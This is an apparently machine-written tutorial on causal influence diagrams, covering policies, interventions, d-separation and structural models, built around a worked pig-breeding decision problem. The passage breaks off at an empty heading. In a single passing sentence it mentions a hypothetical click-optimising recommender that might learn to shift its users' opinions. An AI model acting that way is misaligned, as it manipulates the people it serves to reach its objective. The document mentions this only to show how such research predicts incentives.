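# Policies, expected utility and optimality in causal influence diagrams

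## Background: a decision problem drawn as a causal graph

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent uncertain facts, a decision-maker's choices and the payoffs, and its arrows show dependencies and what the decision-maker knows when choosing. A causal influence diagram (CID) is an influence diagram whose arrows also represent causal relationships, so it can be used to work out what would happen if somebody acted differently. Decision analysts drew the first influence diagrams in the 1970s to advise people on hard choices. Since 2019, AI researchers have used CIDs to reason about what a trained system will do.

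### The pig breeder's problem

Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001), in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, describe a fictitious breeder who raises pigs for four months and then sells them. Once a month a vet tests each pig for a disease, and after each test the pig may get an injection, so there are three decisions in all. The version below, which does not appear in their paper, keeps their numbers but shortens the problem to one visit, one decision, and a sale the month after.

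The pig is either ill or healthy at the visit (H₁). The test comes out positive or negative (T). The breeder sees the result and decides whether to treat the pig (D). A month later the pig is either ill or healthy (H₂). The cost of the injection (U₁) and the sale price (U₂) are both in Danish kroner.

```
H₁ ────> T ─ ─ ─> D ────> U₁
 \               /
  \             /
   └──> H₂ <───┘
         │
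         v
         U₂
```

This is a directed acyclic graph (DAG). It is directed because every edge is an arrow, and acyclic because no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. An arrow runs from a parent to a child, so H₁ and D are the parents of H₂. A node's descendants are the nodes reachable from it by following arrows forward, and its ancestors are those reachable by following arrows backward. Authors differ on whether a node is among its own descendants. For a decision, it is convenient to include it, because the breeder's choice changes when the breeder's way of choosing does.

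Conditional probability distributions (CPDs) supply the numbers that the graph lacks. Each variable has one CPD, a table with a row for each combination of its parents' values. H₁ has no parents, so its table has a single row.

| H₁ = ill | H₁ = healthy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 |

The test misses some ill pigs and raises some false alarms.

| H₁ | T = positive | T = negative |
|---|---|---|
| ill | 0.8 | 0.2 |
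| healthy | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The injection both cures and protects, though neither reliably, and an ill pig sometimes recovers without it.

| H₁ | D | H₂ = ill | H₂ = healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ill | treat | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ill | leave | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| healthy | treat | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| healthy | leave | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The payoffs follow from their parents without any chance. An ill pig goes to slaughter, and a healthy one fetches more as a breeding animal. (Strictly, the two prices are averages over what the market might pay.)

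| Utility variable | Parent's value | Kroner |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, injection | D = treat | −100 |
| U₁, injection | D = leave | 0 |
| U₂, sale | H₂ = healthy | 1000 |
| U₂, sale | H₂ = ill | 300 |

In an ordinary Bayesian network, which is a DAG with a CPD for every variable, the tables multiply together into one joint distribution:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × P(x₂ | pa₂) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of the i-th variable. This factorisation of the network is equivalent to saying that each variable, given its parents' values, is independent of everything that does not descend from it. In this small problem, factorising only reduces the number of values needed to specify the joint distribution over H₁, T, D and H₂ from 15 to 9. This reduction grows quickly as variables are added.

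### What makes the arrows causal

The factorisation is only a claim about probabilities. Any joint distribution of two variables X and Y fits both X → Y and Y → X. Dawid points out in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) that the two graphs differ in meaning only when we read them causally.

Under the causal reading, intervening on a variable replaces its CPD and leaves all the other CPDs unchanged. A hard intervention, written do(X = x), fixes the variable at one value, while a soft intervention replaces the CPD with some other distribution. *Polynomial Constraints in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2012) spells out the assumption behind this rule, which is that each CPD describes an autonomous process, so tampering with one process does not disturb the rest. Suppose someone doctors the vet's kit so that it always reads positive. This changes the table for T but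 not the table for H₂, and the pig is no sicker that day. However, the breeder may now inject a pig that would otherwise have gone untreated, so the doctored kit can still affect the pig's health at sale through D.

Records of how treated pigs have fared can give a misleading estimate of the treatment's effect. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) illustrate the problem with aspirin in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*. In their model, people with worse headaches take larger doses, and worse headaches last longer, so average duration rises with the dose even if aspirin does nothing. To find the effect of assigning a dose, one has to replace the CPD of the dose with one that ignores headache severity, and keep the CPD of duration given dose and severity. They argue more broadly that ordinary probability is enough for this, without special causal notation, provided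 that one writes down a joint distribution covering both the observed world and the altered one. The pig problem has the same solution in either notation.

It does depend on where the tables come from. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, stresses that a graph may correctly describe the independences in observed data and still be wrong about interventions, and that moving from one to the other requires strong assumptions that must be defended. If the figures 0.5 and 0.9 came from farm records, and past vets had kept the drug for the worst cases, the table would mix the effect of the drug with the severity of the disease. A breeder who relied on it would then undervalue the injection. Lauritzen and Nilsson avoid this problem by stipulating the numbers, which a real breeder could not do.

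### Decisions and the missing table

The six variables are of three kinds. H₁, T and H₂ are chance variables, whose values the environment determines. D is a decision variable. U₁ and U₂ are utility variables, and the decision-maker cares about their sum. By convention, circles stand for chance variables, squares for decisions and diamonds (in some papers octagons) for utilities. Lauritzen and Nilsson do not allow a utility variable to have children. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) lifts this restriction because it makes some problems awkward to draw, but the restriction makes no difference to the pig example.

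The arrow from H₁ to H₂ means that the later state of health depends on the earlier one. An arrow into a decision is instead an information link, so the arrow from T to D means that the breeder knows the test result when deciding and may act on it. The parents of a decision are called observations, and a context is one combination of their values. The breeder faces two contexts, a positive test and a negative one. No arrow runs from H₁ to D, which means that the breeder never sees the disease itself.

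Now the gap. Multiply the tables together for the pig and one factor is missing:

P(h₁) × P(t | h₁) × **?** × P(h₂ | h₁, d) × P(u₁ | d) × P(u₂ | h₂)

The missing factor is the CPD of the decision, which would look like this.

| T | D = treat | D = leave |
|---|---|---|
| positive | ? | ? |
| negative | ? | ? |

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a CID as a Bayesian network whose variables are sorted into the three kinds and in which only the non-decision variables have CPDs. A policy supplies the CPDs for the decision variables. Until a policy is chosen, the model contains no overall probability that the pig is ill at sale, only a probability for each combination of earlier health and treatment.

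One could instead survey breeders and fill in the table with how often they treat, but the diagram would then forecast what breeders do and no longer pose a decision problem. Dawid gives the example of deciding whether to take aspirin. I choose the value myself, so the variable has no probability distribution, yet I can still ask how my headache would respond if I took the tablets and if I did not. Leaving out the distribution also makes the diagram easier to modify. Everitt and colleagues observe that the other CPDs make no reference to how the decision is made, so one can add or remove an information link and keep every number in the model. For example, if the breeder bought a perfect test for H₁, the diagram would gain the arrow H₁ → D and no existing table would change.

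### Reading independence off the graph: d-separation

A criterion called d-separation often lets us tell from the graph alone, without the probabilities, whether learning one variable tells us something about another. To apply it to two variables, given a set Z of variables whose values we already know, we trace every path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and look at each run of three neighbouring nodes along the way. Each run follows one of three patterns.

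- **Chain**, A → B → C. Information passes unless B is in Z.
- **Fork**, A ← B → C. Information passes unless B is in Z.
- **Collider**, A → B ← C. Information is blocked unless B, or some descendant of B, is in Z.

A path between two variables is active given a set of variables Z if information can pass through every three consecutive variables on the path. If no path between the two variables is active given Z, then Z d-separates them.

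The pig problem contains all three patterns. H₁ → T → D is a chain. A neighbour who sees the breeder pick up the syringe may reasonably suspect that the pig is ill. But if the neighbour already knows the test result, seeing the syringe adds nothing about the disease, because the result was the only information the breeder had. This holds whatever rule the breeder follows.

The path T ← H₁ → H₂ is a fork. Earlier illness makes both a positive test and illness at sale more likely, so the two are correlated even though the test does not harm the pig. Knowing H₁ blocks this path, but the path T → D → H₂ remains open because the test result may have led to treatment. The test is therefore useless for predicting health at sale only when both H₁ and D are known.

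The collider, H₁ → H₂ ← D, is the pattern that people find odd. Suppose the breeder ignores the test and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to treat the pig. The probability that the pig was ill at the visit is then 0.1 whether or not it got the injection. This changes if we learn that the pig was ill at sale. Among treated pigs, 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 are ill on both dates and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 fell ill in between, so the probability of earlier illness is 0.05/0.14, or about 0.36. Among untreated pigs, the same calculation gives 0.09/0.27, or about 0.33. Once we know the pig was ill at sale, the result of the coin toss is therefore weak evidence about its earlier health. Learning the sale price would have the same effect as a veterinary report, because U₂ descends from H₂ and shows which state the pig was in.

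Everitt and colleagues cite two theorems about d-separation from work of the late 1980s and 1990s. If Z d-separates two variables, they are independent given Z under every choice of CPDs for that graph. If Z does not d-separate them, some choice of CPDs makes them dependent given Z, but other choices can still make them independent, as the coin toss did for H₁ and D before anyone knew the pig's health at sale.

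### Where the formalism came from

*Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard, Matheson and colleagues, 2006) dates the first use of influence diagrams to 1973. The task was to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to put a value on information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected. There were too many scenarios for a decision tree, which needs a branch for each one. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 1981, reprinted 2005) presented the new diagram as something that a computer can process and a layperson can read. *Influence Diagrams for Statistical Modelling* (Smith, 1989) later put their results about independence on a rigorous footing. Early methods for solving the diagrams assumed perfect recall, meaning that the decision-maker remembers every earlier observation and choice. Lauritzen and Nilsson dropped this assumption in 2001 with limited memory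 influence diagrams (LIMIDs), where the arrows into a decision, called information links, show exactly what the decision-maker knows and takes into account. Information links have the same meaning in CIDs.

Heckerman and Shachter (1994) used the term "causal influence diagram" in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, and a bet on a fair coin shows why they wanted it. I win with probability one half whether I call heads or tails, so an ordinary influence diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from my call to my winning. But on any given toss my call decides whether I win, so their causal diagrams must include the arrow. In 2002 Dawid set out influence diagrams for causal modelling, and Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, credit him with the model they use, in which a decision has no function attached until an agent selects one. Influence diagrams had been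 used to help people make better decisions. In papers from 2019 on, Everitt's group instead used them to predict what a machine learning system will do if training has made it good at its objective. One of their examples is a recommender whose objective is to get clicks, and which might learn to shift its users' opinions to get them. Friedl and colleagues now use causal influence diagrams to study whether training can make an AI system report honestly what it believes.

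Papers define "policy" differently. In Lauritzen and Nilsson, a "policy" belongs to a single decision, and the full set of policies is a "strategy". Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) call roughly the same two things "local" and "global" decision strategies. In the papers by Everitt's group and by Friedl and colleagues, "policy" means the full set. It is least confusing to call the CPD at one decision a "decision rule" and the whole collection a "policy". With a single decision, like the breeder's, the two are the same, so the distinction matters only when there are several.

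## Policies: one conditional distribution for each decision

A decision rule π(d | pa_D) fills in the missing table for a decision D. It assigns a probability to each option d in each context pa_D, and the probabilities in any one context add up to 1. A policy π contains one decision rule for each decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses these definitions for problems with any number of decisions.

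The breeder has one decision with two options and two contexts, so a rule consists of two numbers, the probability of treating a pig that tests positive and the probability of treating one that tests negative. Here is one such rule.

| T | D = treat | D = leave |
|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| negative | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A rule is deterministic, or "pure", if every row puts probability 1 on a single option, and otherwise it is stochastic. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls a rule fully stochastic if every option has positive probability in every context, as in the table above. Such rules are convenient for calculation because probabilities conditional on any option are defined in every context that has positive probability. If the breeder never treats, however, there are no treated pigs, so the probability of illness among them is undefined.

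With two options and two contexts there are exactly four deterministic rules. The names come from Lauritzen and Nilsson.

| Rule | After a positive test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|
| never | leave | leave |
| always | treat | treat |
| direct | treat | leave |
| reverse | leave | treat |

Reverse is a policy even though nobody would choose it, because any way of filling in the table counts. All the rules together form a square, with the probability of treating after a positive test on one axis and after a negative test on the other. The four deterministic rules are the corners. The coin toss from the earlier example is at the centre, and the rule with 0.9 and 0.2 is close to the corner for direct.

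Some papers allow only deterministic policies. Zhang, Qi and Poole (1993), in *Incremental computation of the value of perfect information in stepwise-decomposable influence diagrams*, build a policy from "decision functions", each of which picks one option per context. Lauritzen and Nilsson also allow stochastic policies. Excluding stochastic policies does not lower the maximum expected utility for a single decision-maker who is free to choose a separate rule at each decision, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any stochastic one.

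### How many policies there are

A decision with k options and m contexts has k^m deterministic rules, because each rule picks one of the k options in each context. The breeder's decision has 2² = 4. *Sequential Decisions*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes someone who hears one of three weather forecasts and then takes an umbrella or leaves it, which gives 2³ = 8 rules.

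The number of contexts grows exponentially with the number of observations. A yes-or-no decision with n yes-or-no observations has 2ⁿ contexts and so 2^(2ⁿ) deterministic rules. That is 4 rules for one observation, 16 for two, 256 for three and about 4.3 billion for five.

With several decisions, the number of possible policies is the product of the numbers of rules for each decision. Lauritzen and Nilsson's original problem has three monthly decisions and comes in two versions. In one, the breeder keeps no records and knows only the current test result and the pig's age. In the other, the breeder remembers every earlier test and injection, so the second decision has three observations and the third has five.

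| Decision | Contexts, current test only | Rules | Contexts, full history | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Month 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| Month 3 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| All three | 6 | 64 | 42 | 2⁴² |

The first version has 64 deterministic policies and the second has 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion. With a fourth visit, the numbers become 256 and 2¹⁷⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁵¹. Trying every policy is therefore practical only for the first version.

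Many of the 4.4 trillion policies differ only in rows for contexts that never occur. For example, if the breeder never treats in month 1, no pig in month 2 will have had an injection in month 1, yet the rule for month 2 still has rows for such pigs. If the earlier rules are deterministic, the past test results determine the breeder's past choices, so the treatment in month 3 can vary only with three tests, the treatment in month 2 with two, and the treatment in month 1 with one. This leaves 2² × 2⁴ × 2⁸ = 16,384 policies that differ in what they do to some pig. The extra rows are still needed, because a change to the rule for month 1 can make those contexts occur.

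### What a rule may depend on

The two versions have the same pigs, test and drug, and differ only in the arrows into the decisions. A decision rule can depend only on the parents of its decision, so adding an information link enlarges the set of policies.

Older work on influence diagrams required perfect recall, meaning that nothing is forgotten. Zhang and colleagues list this as one of five traditional constraints. The other four are that the diagram has no cycles, its decisions come in a fixed order, it has a single utility variable, and that variable has no children. Poole and Mackworth state perfect recall formally as a rule about arrows. If one decision comes before another, the earlier decision and all its parents must also be parents of the later one. Some authors left these memory arrows out of the drawing to reduce clutter, so readers had to supply them.

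This makes old and new diagrams easy to misread. Suppose a diagram of the three-month problem has one arrow into each decision, from that month's test. It represents the problem with 4.4 trillion policies under the no-forgetting convention, but the problem with 64 under the limited-memory convention, which van Merwijk and colleagues follow and which also applies to CIDs.

One reason to prefer limited memory is that the full history may be unavailable, as on a farm without records or in a series of decisions by different people who speak to each other only briefly. Another is that memory may be worth very little. In Lauritzen and Nilsson's example, the best policy earns an average of 729 kroner per pig with full records and 727 without them, so keeping records is not worthwhile if it costs more than two kroner per pig.

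Dropping the old convention makes a missing arrow ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues point out that the arrow may be missing either because the decision-maker lacks the information or because the information is irrelevant to the decision. In their example, an oil prospector runs a test, decides whether to drill, and later decides how to sell the oil. By the time of the sale, the prospector knows how much oil there is and how good it is, so the test result is irrelevant. The modeller can then omit the arrow from the test to the sale even if the prospector remembers the result. The set of policies is the same whichever reason applies.

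An agent can also forget in a way that the arrows do not show. Lauritzen and Nilsson's breeder knows the pig's age, and so can use one treatment rule in month 1 and another in month 3. A breeder who could not tell the months apart would have to use the same rule every time, which would reduce the number of deterministic policies from 64 to 4. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes forgetful agents, which have lost an earlier observation or choice, from absent-minded agents, which do not know whether they have already made the decision. The ordinary diagram can be the same for both, so the paper adds a node for each decision rule. An absent-minded agent has one such node with arrows to several decisions.

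### Separate rules randomise separately

Suppose the breeder wants to run a trial in which half the pigs get an injection every month and the other half never get one. The breeder keeps no records, and tosses a coin at each visit to decide whether to inject. Each of the eight possible courses of treatment then has probability 1/8, so only a quarter of the pigs end up with all three injections or none, and the rest get one or two.

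No other choice of three rules will produce the trial. Given the test results, the probability of a course of treatment is a product of separate terms:

π₁(d₁ | t₁) × π₂(d₂ | t₂) × π₃(d₃ | t₃)

The decisions may still be correlated overall, because an ill pig tends to test positive month after month. But any randomness the rules add at one visit is independent of what they add at the next.

To coordinate the visits, all three decisions must be able to depend on a common random quantity. For example, the breeder can toss one coin at the start and chalk the result on the pen. In the diagram, this is a new variable C with arrows to all three decisions, and each month the breeder treats if the mark is heads. Full records would work just as well, because the breeder could toss a coin in month 1 and copy the first choice afterwards.

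In game theory, a set of separate rules is a behavioural policy, and a single random draw from the deterministic policies is a mixed policy. Here "policy" on its own means a behavioural policy. Fox and colleagues represent a mixed policy with a variable like the chalk mark. It has no parents, it is a parent of every decision the agent makes, and each of its values is a deterministic policy. They class it as a decision because the agent chooses its distribution. Mixed policies take many more numbers to write down than behavioural ones. In the record-free version of the pig problem, three separate rules need 6 probabilities, one for each context, while a distribution over the 64 deterministic policies needs 63.

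Fox and colleagues show why someone might want the extra freedom with a variant of matching pennies, a game in which Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. Bob must submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, and he forfeits if the two disagree. He is forgetful, so he can't recall what he submitted. If he always plays the same side, Alice can exploit him. If he tosses a separate coin each time, he forfeits half the time. If both decisions use the same coin toss, he stays unpredictable and never forfeits. This benefit depends on an opponent who can adapt to Bob's policy. When the environment and any opponent's policy are fixed, a forgetful agent always has a deterministic policy that does at least as well.

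Absent-mindedness reverses the lesson, because independent random choices can then help. In a well-known puzzle that Fox and colleagues revisit, a driver passes two exits that look alike and so must use the same rule at both. Taking the first exit gives a utility of 0, taking the second gives 4, and driving past both gives 1. Always exiting therefore gives 0 and never exiting gives 1, but exiting with probability 1/3 each time gives an expected utility of (2/3 × 1/3) × 4 + (2/3)² × 1 = 4/3. The draws must be independent because a driver who made one random choice and followed it at both exits could never take the second exit. The usual definition of a policy lets the rule for each decision be chosen freely, so it excludes this puzzle unless one adds the requirement that two of the rules be equal.

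### The same policy written as a function

In a structural causal model, each variable is a deterministic function of its parents and a noise variable of its own, so all the randomness sits in the noise. Everitt and colleagues use this form in *Agent Incentives*. Their policy for a single decision is a function

d = π(pa_D, ε_D)

where ε_D is the decision's private noise. Suppose the breeder's noise is the roll of a fair ten-sided die. After a positive test the breeder treats on a roll of 1 to 9, and after a negative test on a roll of 1 or 2. This reproduces the table with 0.9 and 0.2.

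Different functions can produce the same table. If the breeder instead treats on a 9 or 10 after a negative test, and nothing else changes, the probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.2. But the two functions give different probabilities that a pig treated after a negative test would also have been treated if the test had been positive. Under the first function, the roll must have been 1 or 2, so the pig would certainly have been treated. Under the second, the roll was 9 or 10, and only a 9 leads to treatment after a positive test, so the probability is one half. The function therefore determines the answers to counterfactual questions that the decision rule leaves undetermined. Everitt and colleagues need the function because they define some of an agent's incentives through counterfactuals, but the table is enough to compute expected utility.

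Their formulation also differs slightly from the tabular one in that the model fixes the distribution of the noise and the agent chooses only the function. A breeder with a ten-sided die can treat with probability 0.2 or 0.3 but not 0.25, and a breeder whose noise never varies has only the four deterministic rules. The model also makes the noise variables independent of one another. If one extends it to several decisions, this assumption makes the randomization in each decision independent of the others, as separate rules do in the tabular version.

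### Choosing a policy is a soft intervention

Hammond and colleagues give a general formula for a soft intervention. If it replaces the CPDs of the variables in a set **Y**, the new joint distribution is

∏ I(y | pa*_Y) × ∏ P(v | pa_V)

where the first product runs over the variables in **Y**, with their new CPDs I, and the second runs over all the others, with their old ones. The asterisk allows the intervention to change a variable's parents as well. Put the decisions in **Y** and the decision rules in place of I, keep the parents as they are, and the formula gives the joint distribution under a policy. Hammond and colleagues accordingly remark that influence diagrams in effect model decisions as causal interventions.

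An intervention normally replaces a CPD, but a decision has no CPD to replace. We can supply one by starting from an arbitrary reference policy, such as tossing a coin at every decision, and treating every other policy as an intervention on it. The choice of reference policy does not matter, since the intervention overwrites it.

Two of the breeder's four deterministic rules are also hard interventions. "Always" is do(D = treat) and "never" is do(D = leave), and under either rule the test result has no effect on the treatment. "Direct" is not a hard intervention, because it sets D to different values for different test results. Everitt and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on agent incentives, note that the older decision analysis literature also separates the value of controlling a variable's distribution from the value of forcing one outcome. Control is worth at least as much, because forcing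 an outcome is the special case of control that puts all the probability on that outcome. So the breeder's best rule is at least as good as the better of "always" and "never".

Unlike soft interventions in general, a policy cannot give D a new parent, because adding an information link would create a different decision problem.

Once choosing a policy counts as an intervention, its order relative to other interventions can matter. *Discovering Agents* (2022) distinguishes changes made before an agent selects its policy, which the agent can adapt to, from changes made afterwards. If the test kit is doctored, as in the earlier example, a breeder already committed to "direct" will inject every pig, while a breeder who learns of the doctoring before choosing a policy can ignore the test and choose between "always" and "never".

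### A whole process as one decision

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw an MDP with a separate decision at each time step and an information link from the current state to the current action. If the agent does not know how the states evolve or what earns a reward, they add links to the current action from earlier states, actions and rewards, because this history is evidence about what the agent does not know.

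The same process also fits into a diagram with one decision. Let the options of a new decision D be complete policies for the process, and turn each action Aₜ into a chance variable with D as an extra parent. Its CPD simply carries out whichever policy the agent chose:

P(aₜ | sₜ, D = π) = πₜ(aₜ | sₜ)

For any given π, every state, action and reward then has the same probability as before. The record-free pig problem works the same way, although it is not strictly an MDP because the breeder sees test results, never the pig's true state. Its single decision would have 64 options and no observations, and therefore only one context. The formula k^m then gives 64¹ = 64 deterministic rules, matching the earlier count.

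Everitt and colleagues use this construction to argue that the theorems in *Agent Incentives* apply widely, even though they cover only diagrams with one decision. They also suggest fixing the rules at later decisions in advance. If the breeder settles on "direct" for months 2 and 3, those decisions become chance variables, and only the rule for month 1 remains to be chosen. Authors draw either one decision node for the policy or one for each step, depending on which suits them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) does the first, and *Discovering Agents* does the second.

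Replacing the three decisions with a single decision D hides some of the structure, because the graph alone no longer shows which policies are available. To model a better test in month 2, the modeller has to rewrite D's list of options instead of adding an arrow to the second decision. Randomising also means something different, because a stochastic rule at D draws a whole policy once, at the start, so D behaves like the chalk mark on the pen. The breeder without records could run the all-or-nothing trial after all, by putting probability one half on "always" for all three months and one half on "never".

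## From a policy to a full joint distribution

Once a policy π fills the gap in the factorisation, every full assignment, meaning one value for each variable, has a probability:

P_π(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ P(v | pa_V) × ∏ π(d | pa_D)

The first product runs over the chance and utility variables and the second over the decisions. For the pig, this is

P_π(h₁, t, d, h₂, u₁, u₂) = P(h₁) × P(t | h₁) × π(d | t) × P(h₂ | h₁, d) × P(u₁ | d) × P(u₂ | h₂)

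Lauritzen and Nilsson define the joint distribution under a policy this way, as do Hammond and colleagues. We need to check that the product is a probability distribution and that the tables we multiplied are its conditional probabilities.

### Why the product is a distribution

No factor is negative, so it is enough to show that the product sums to 1 over all assignments. Because the graph has no cycles, we can list the variables so that parents always come before their children, for example H₁, T, D, H₂, U₁, U₂. Write fᵢ for the factor of the i-th variable, whether it is a given CPD or a decision rule. The last variable on the list has no children, so its value appears only in its own factor. Sum over that value first:

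Σ f₁ × … × fₙ = f₁ × … × fₙ₋₁ × Σ fₙ(vₙ | paₙ) = f₁ × … × fₙ₋₁

The sum on the right is 1 because every row of a CPD adds up to 1. With the last variable removed, the one before it has no children, so the same step removes that one too. Repeating the step back to the first variable leaves 1. In the pig problem, the step that removes D works for any decision rule, because each row of a decision rule also adds up to 1.

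The argument fails for a graph with a cycle, which has no last variable to start from. Suppose A and B are yes-or-no variables and each copies the other. The product is 1 for both assignments where A and B match, so the total is 2. If A copies B but B does the opposite of A, the product is 0 for every assignment, so the total is 0.

### The tables as conditional probabilities

If we stop the summation early, after removing every variable later than V_k, what remains is the joint distribution of the first k variables:

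P_π(v₁, …, v_k) = P_π(v₁, …, v_k₋₁) × f_k(v_k | pa_k)

Now sum both sides over the earlier variables that are not parents of V_k. The factor f_k does not depend on them, so it comes outside the sum:

P_π(v_k, pa_k) = P_π(pa_k) × f_k(v_k | pa_k)

Dividing by P_π(pa_k) gives P_π(v_k | pa_k) = f_k(v_k | pa_k), so the table f_k is the true conditional distribution. This holds for decision rules as well as the given CPDs. A diagram plus a policy is therefore an ordinary Bayesian network. Hammond and colleagues count the diagram as causal only if this network is a causal Bayesian network under every policy the agent could pick.

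The division is valid only if the parents' values have positive probability. If the breeder never treats, the rows of H₂'s table for treated pigs are always multiplied by zero, so changing the 0.5 in those rows to 0.99 would not affect the joint distribution. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) points out that a joint distribution does not determine the conditional probabilities in such rows, and so relies on the model's tables. A CID must also list every row, because a row that has no effect under one policy may matter under another.

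Before the breeder chooses a policy, even the rows that will matter are not yet conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is a ratio, and the denominator here would be the probability that a pig is ill at the visit and gets an injection, which doesn't exist without a policy. The entry 0.5 means only that such a pig has an even chance of being ill at sale. Lauritzen and Nilsson describe the tables at this stage as families of distributions indexed by the parents' values. Gutmann (2025), in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, mentions "kernels" as a name for such factors, which one can write down first and multiply into a joint distribution later. The tables for H₁ and T are already ordinary probabilities, because neither variable has a decision upstream.

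Lauritzen and Nilsson also note that the product is not a joint distribution if one of the decision rules is missing. In the pig example, the product without π(d | t) sums to 2 because it consists of two distributions, one for D = treat and one for D = leave, each of which sums to 1.

Under the causal reading, these are the distributions after do(D = treat) and do(D = leave). Richens and Everitt (2024) state the general rule, the truncated factorisation, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. The distribution after do(X = x) is the product of all the factors except the one for X, with probability 0 for any assignment in which X has a different value. When X is a decision without a policy, there is no factor to drop. So even before anyone has chosen a policy, we can use a diagram with a single decision to predict what would happen if every pig got the injection. With several decisions,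 we would have to fix all of them to make such a prediction.

### The pig under "direct"

Suppose the breeder treats a pig only if the test is positive. The factor π(d | t) is always 1 or 0, and it gives probability 0 to half of the 16 combinations of H₁, T, D and H₂. The utilities are functions of D and H₂, so they add no rows to the table.

| H₁ | T | D | H₂ | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
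| ill | positive | treat | ill | 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.040 |
| ill | positive | treat | healthy | 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.040 |
| ill | negative | leave | ill | 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.9 | 0.018 |
| ill | negative | leave | healthy | 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.002 |
| healthy | positive | treat | ill | 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.009 |
| healthy | positive | treat | healthy | 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 | 0.081 |
| healthy | negative | leave | ill | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.2 | 0.162 |
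| healthy | negative | leave | healthy | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 | 0.648 |

The pig is ill at sale in four of the rows, whose probabilities sum to 0.040 + 0.018 + 0.009 + 0.162 = 0.229. Most of this comes from pigs that were healthy at the visit, correctly tested negative, and caught the disease afterwards.

If the breeder never treats, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. If the breeder always treats, it is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14. In a herd of 1,000 pigs, "always" uses 1,000 injections to prevent an average of 130 cases, while "direct" uses about 170 injections to prevent 41. Each injection prevents nearly twice as many cases under "direct", but that policy leaves many preventable cases.

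### The structural version

The joint distribution gives the frequency of each outcome, but we can't use it to work out what would have happened to a particular pig if the breeder had acted differently. For that we need functions in place of tables. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, introduced the structural causal influence model (SCIM) for this purpose. A SCIM is a structural causal model in which a decision has noise but no function until a policy supplies one. If F is the set of given functions and π is the policy, the completed model has the functions F ∪ {π}. Carey and colleagues name both Dawid's model and the "Howard canonical form" of Heckerman and Shachter as forerunners of the idea.

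A SCIM plus a policy is an ordinary structural causal model. Everitt and colleagues note that the standard definitions of interventions and counterfactuals therefore apply to it. An intervention replaces a function, and a counterfactual does the same while holding the noise at values consistent with what actually happened.

All the probabilities in the pig problem are multiples of one tenth, so the noise can be three rolls of a fair ten-sided die, one for each chance variable.

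- **H₁** is ill on a roll of 1.
- **T** is positive on a roll of 1 to 8 if the pig is ill, and only on a 1 if it is healthy.
- **H₂** is ill if the roll is no higher than a threshold. For a pig that was ill at the visit, the threshold is 5 with treatment and 9 without. For a pig that was healthy, it is 1 with treatment and 2 without.

There are 1,000 equally likely combinations of rolls. Under "direct", each combination determines everything else, and 229 of them lead to a pig that is ill at sale.

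Now take a pig that tested negative, got no injection, and was ill at sale. Would an injection have kept it healthy? Hammond and colleagues describe the standard method, due to Judea Pearl, which has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Keep only the combinations of rolls that fit the evidence. There are 18 in which the pig was already ill at the visit and 162 in which it was healthy, or 180 in total.
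2. **Action.** Replace the breeder's function with D = treat.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute H₂ with the same rolls. The pig is still ill in 10 of the 18 combinations and in 81 of the 162.

The injection would therefore have saved the pig in 89 of 180 cases, a probability of about 0.49.

This answer depends on the functions as well as the tables. Suppose instead that high rolls make treated pigs ill, with 6 to 10 doing so if the pig was ill at the visit and only 10 if it was healthy. Every table stays the same, but now only 8 of the 180 combinations leave the pig ill despite treatment, and the probability that the injection would have saved it rises to 0.96. The injection never harms a pig in the original model, but in the new one a healthy pig with a roll of 10 falls ill only if it gets the injection. No trial could distinguish the models, because nobody can observe the same pig both with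 and without treatment.

A similar ambiguity arises when the decision-maker randomises, since many functions can implement the same stochastic rule. When nothing is known about how an agent randomises, Hammond and colleagues propose assuming a separate, independent draw for each decision rule and each context. For example, the breeder might treat with probability 0.9 after a positive test and 0.2 after a negative one. Under their assumption, a pig that was treated after a negative test would also have been treated after a positive test with probability 0.9. The two ways of reading a single die considered earlier gave 1 and one half for this probability.

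### Conditioning on a decision and intervening on it

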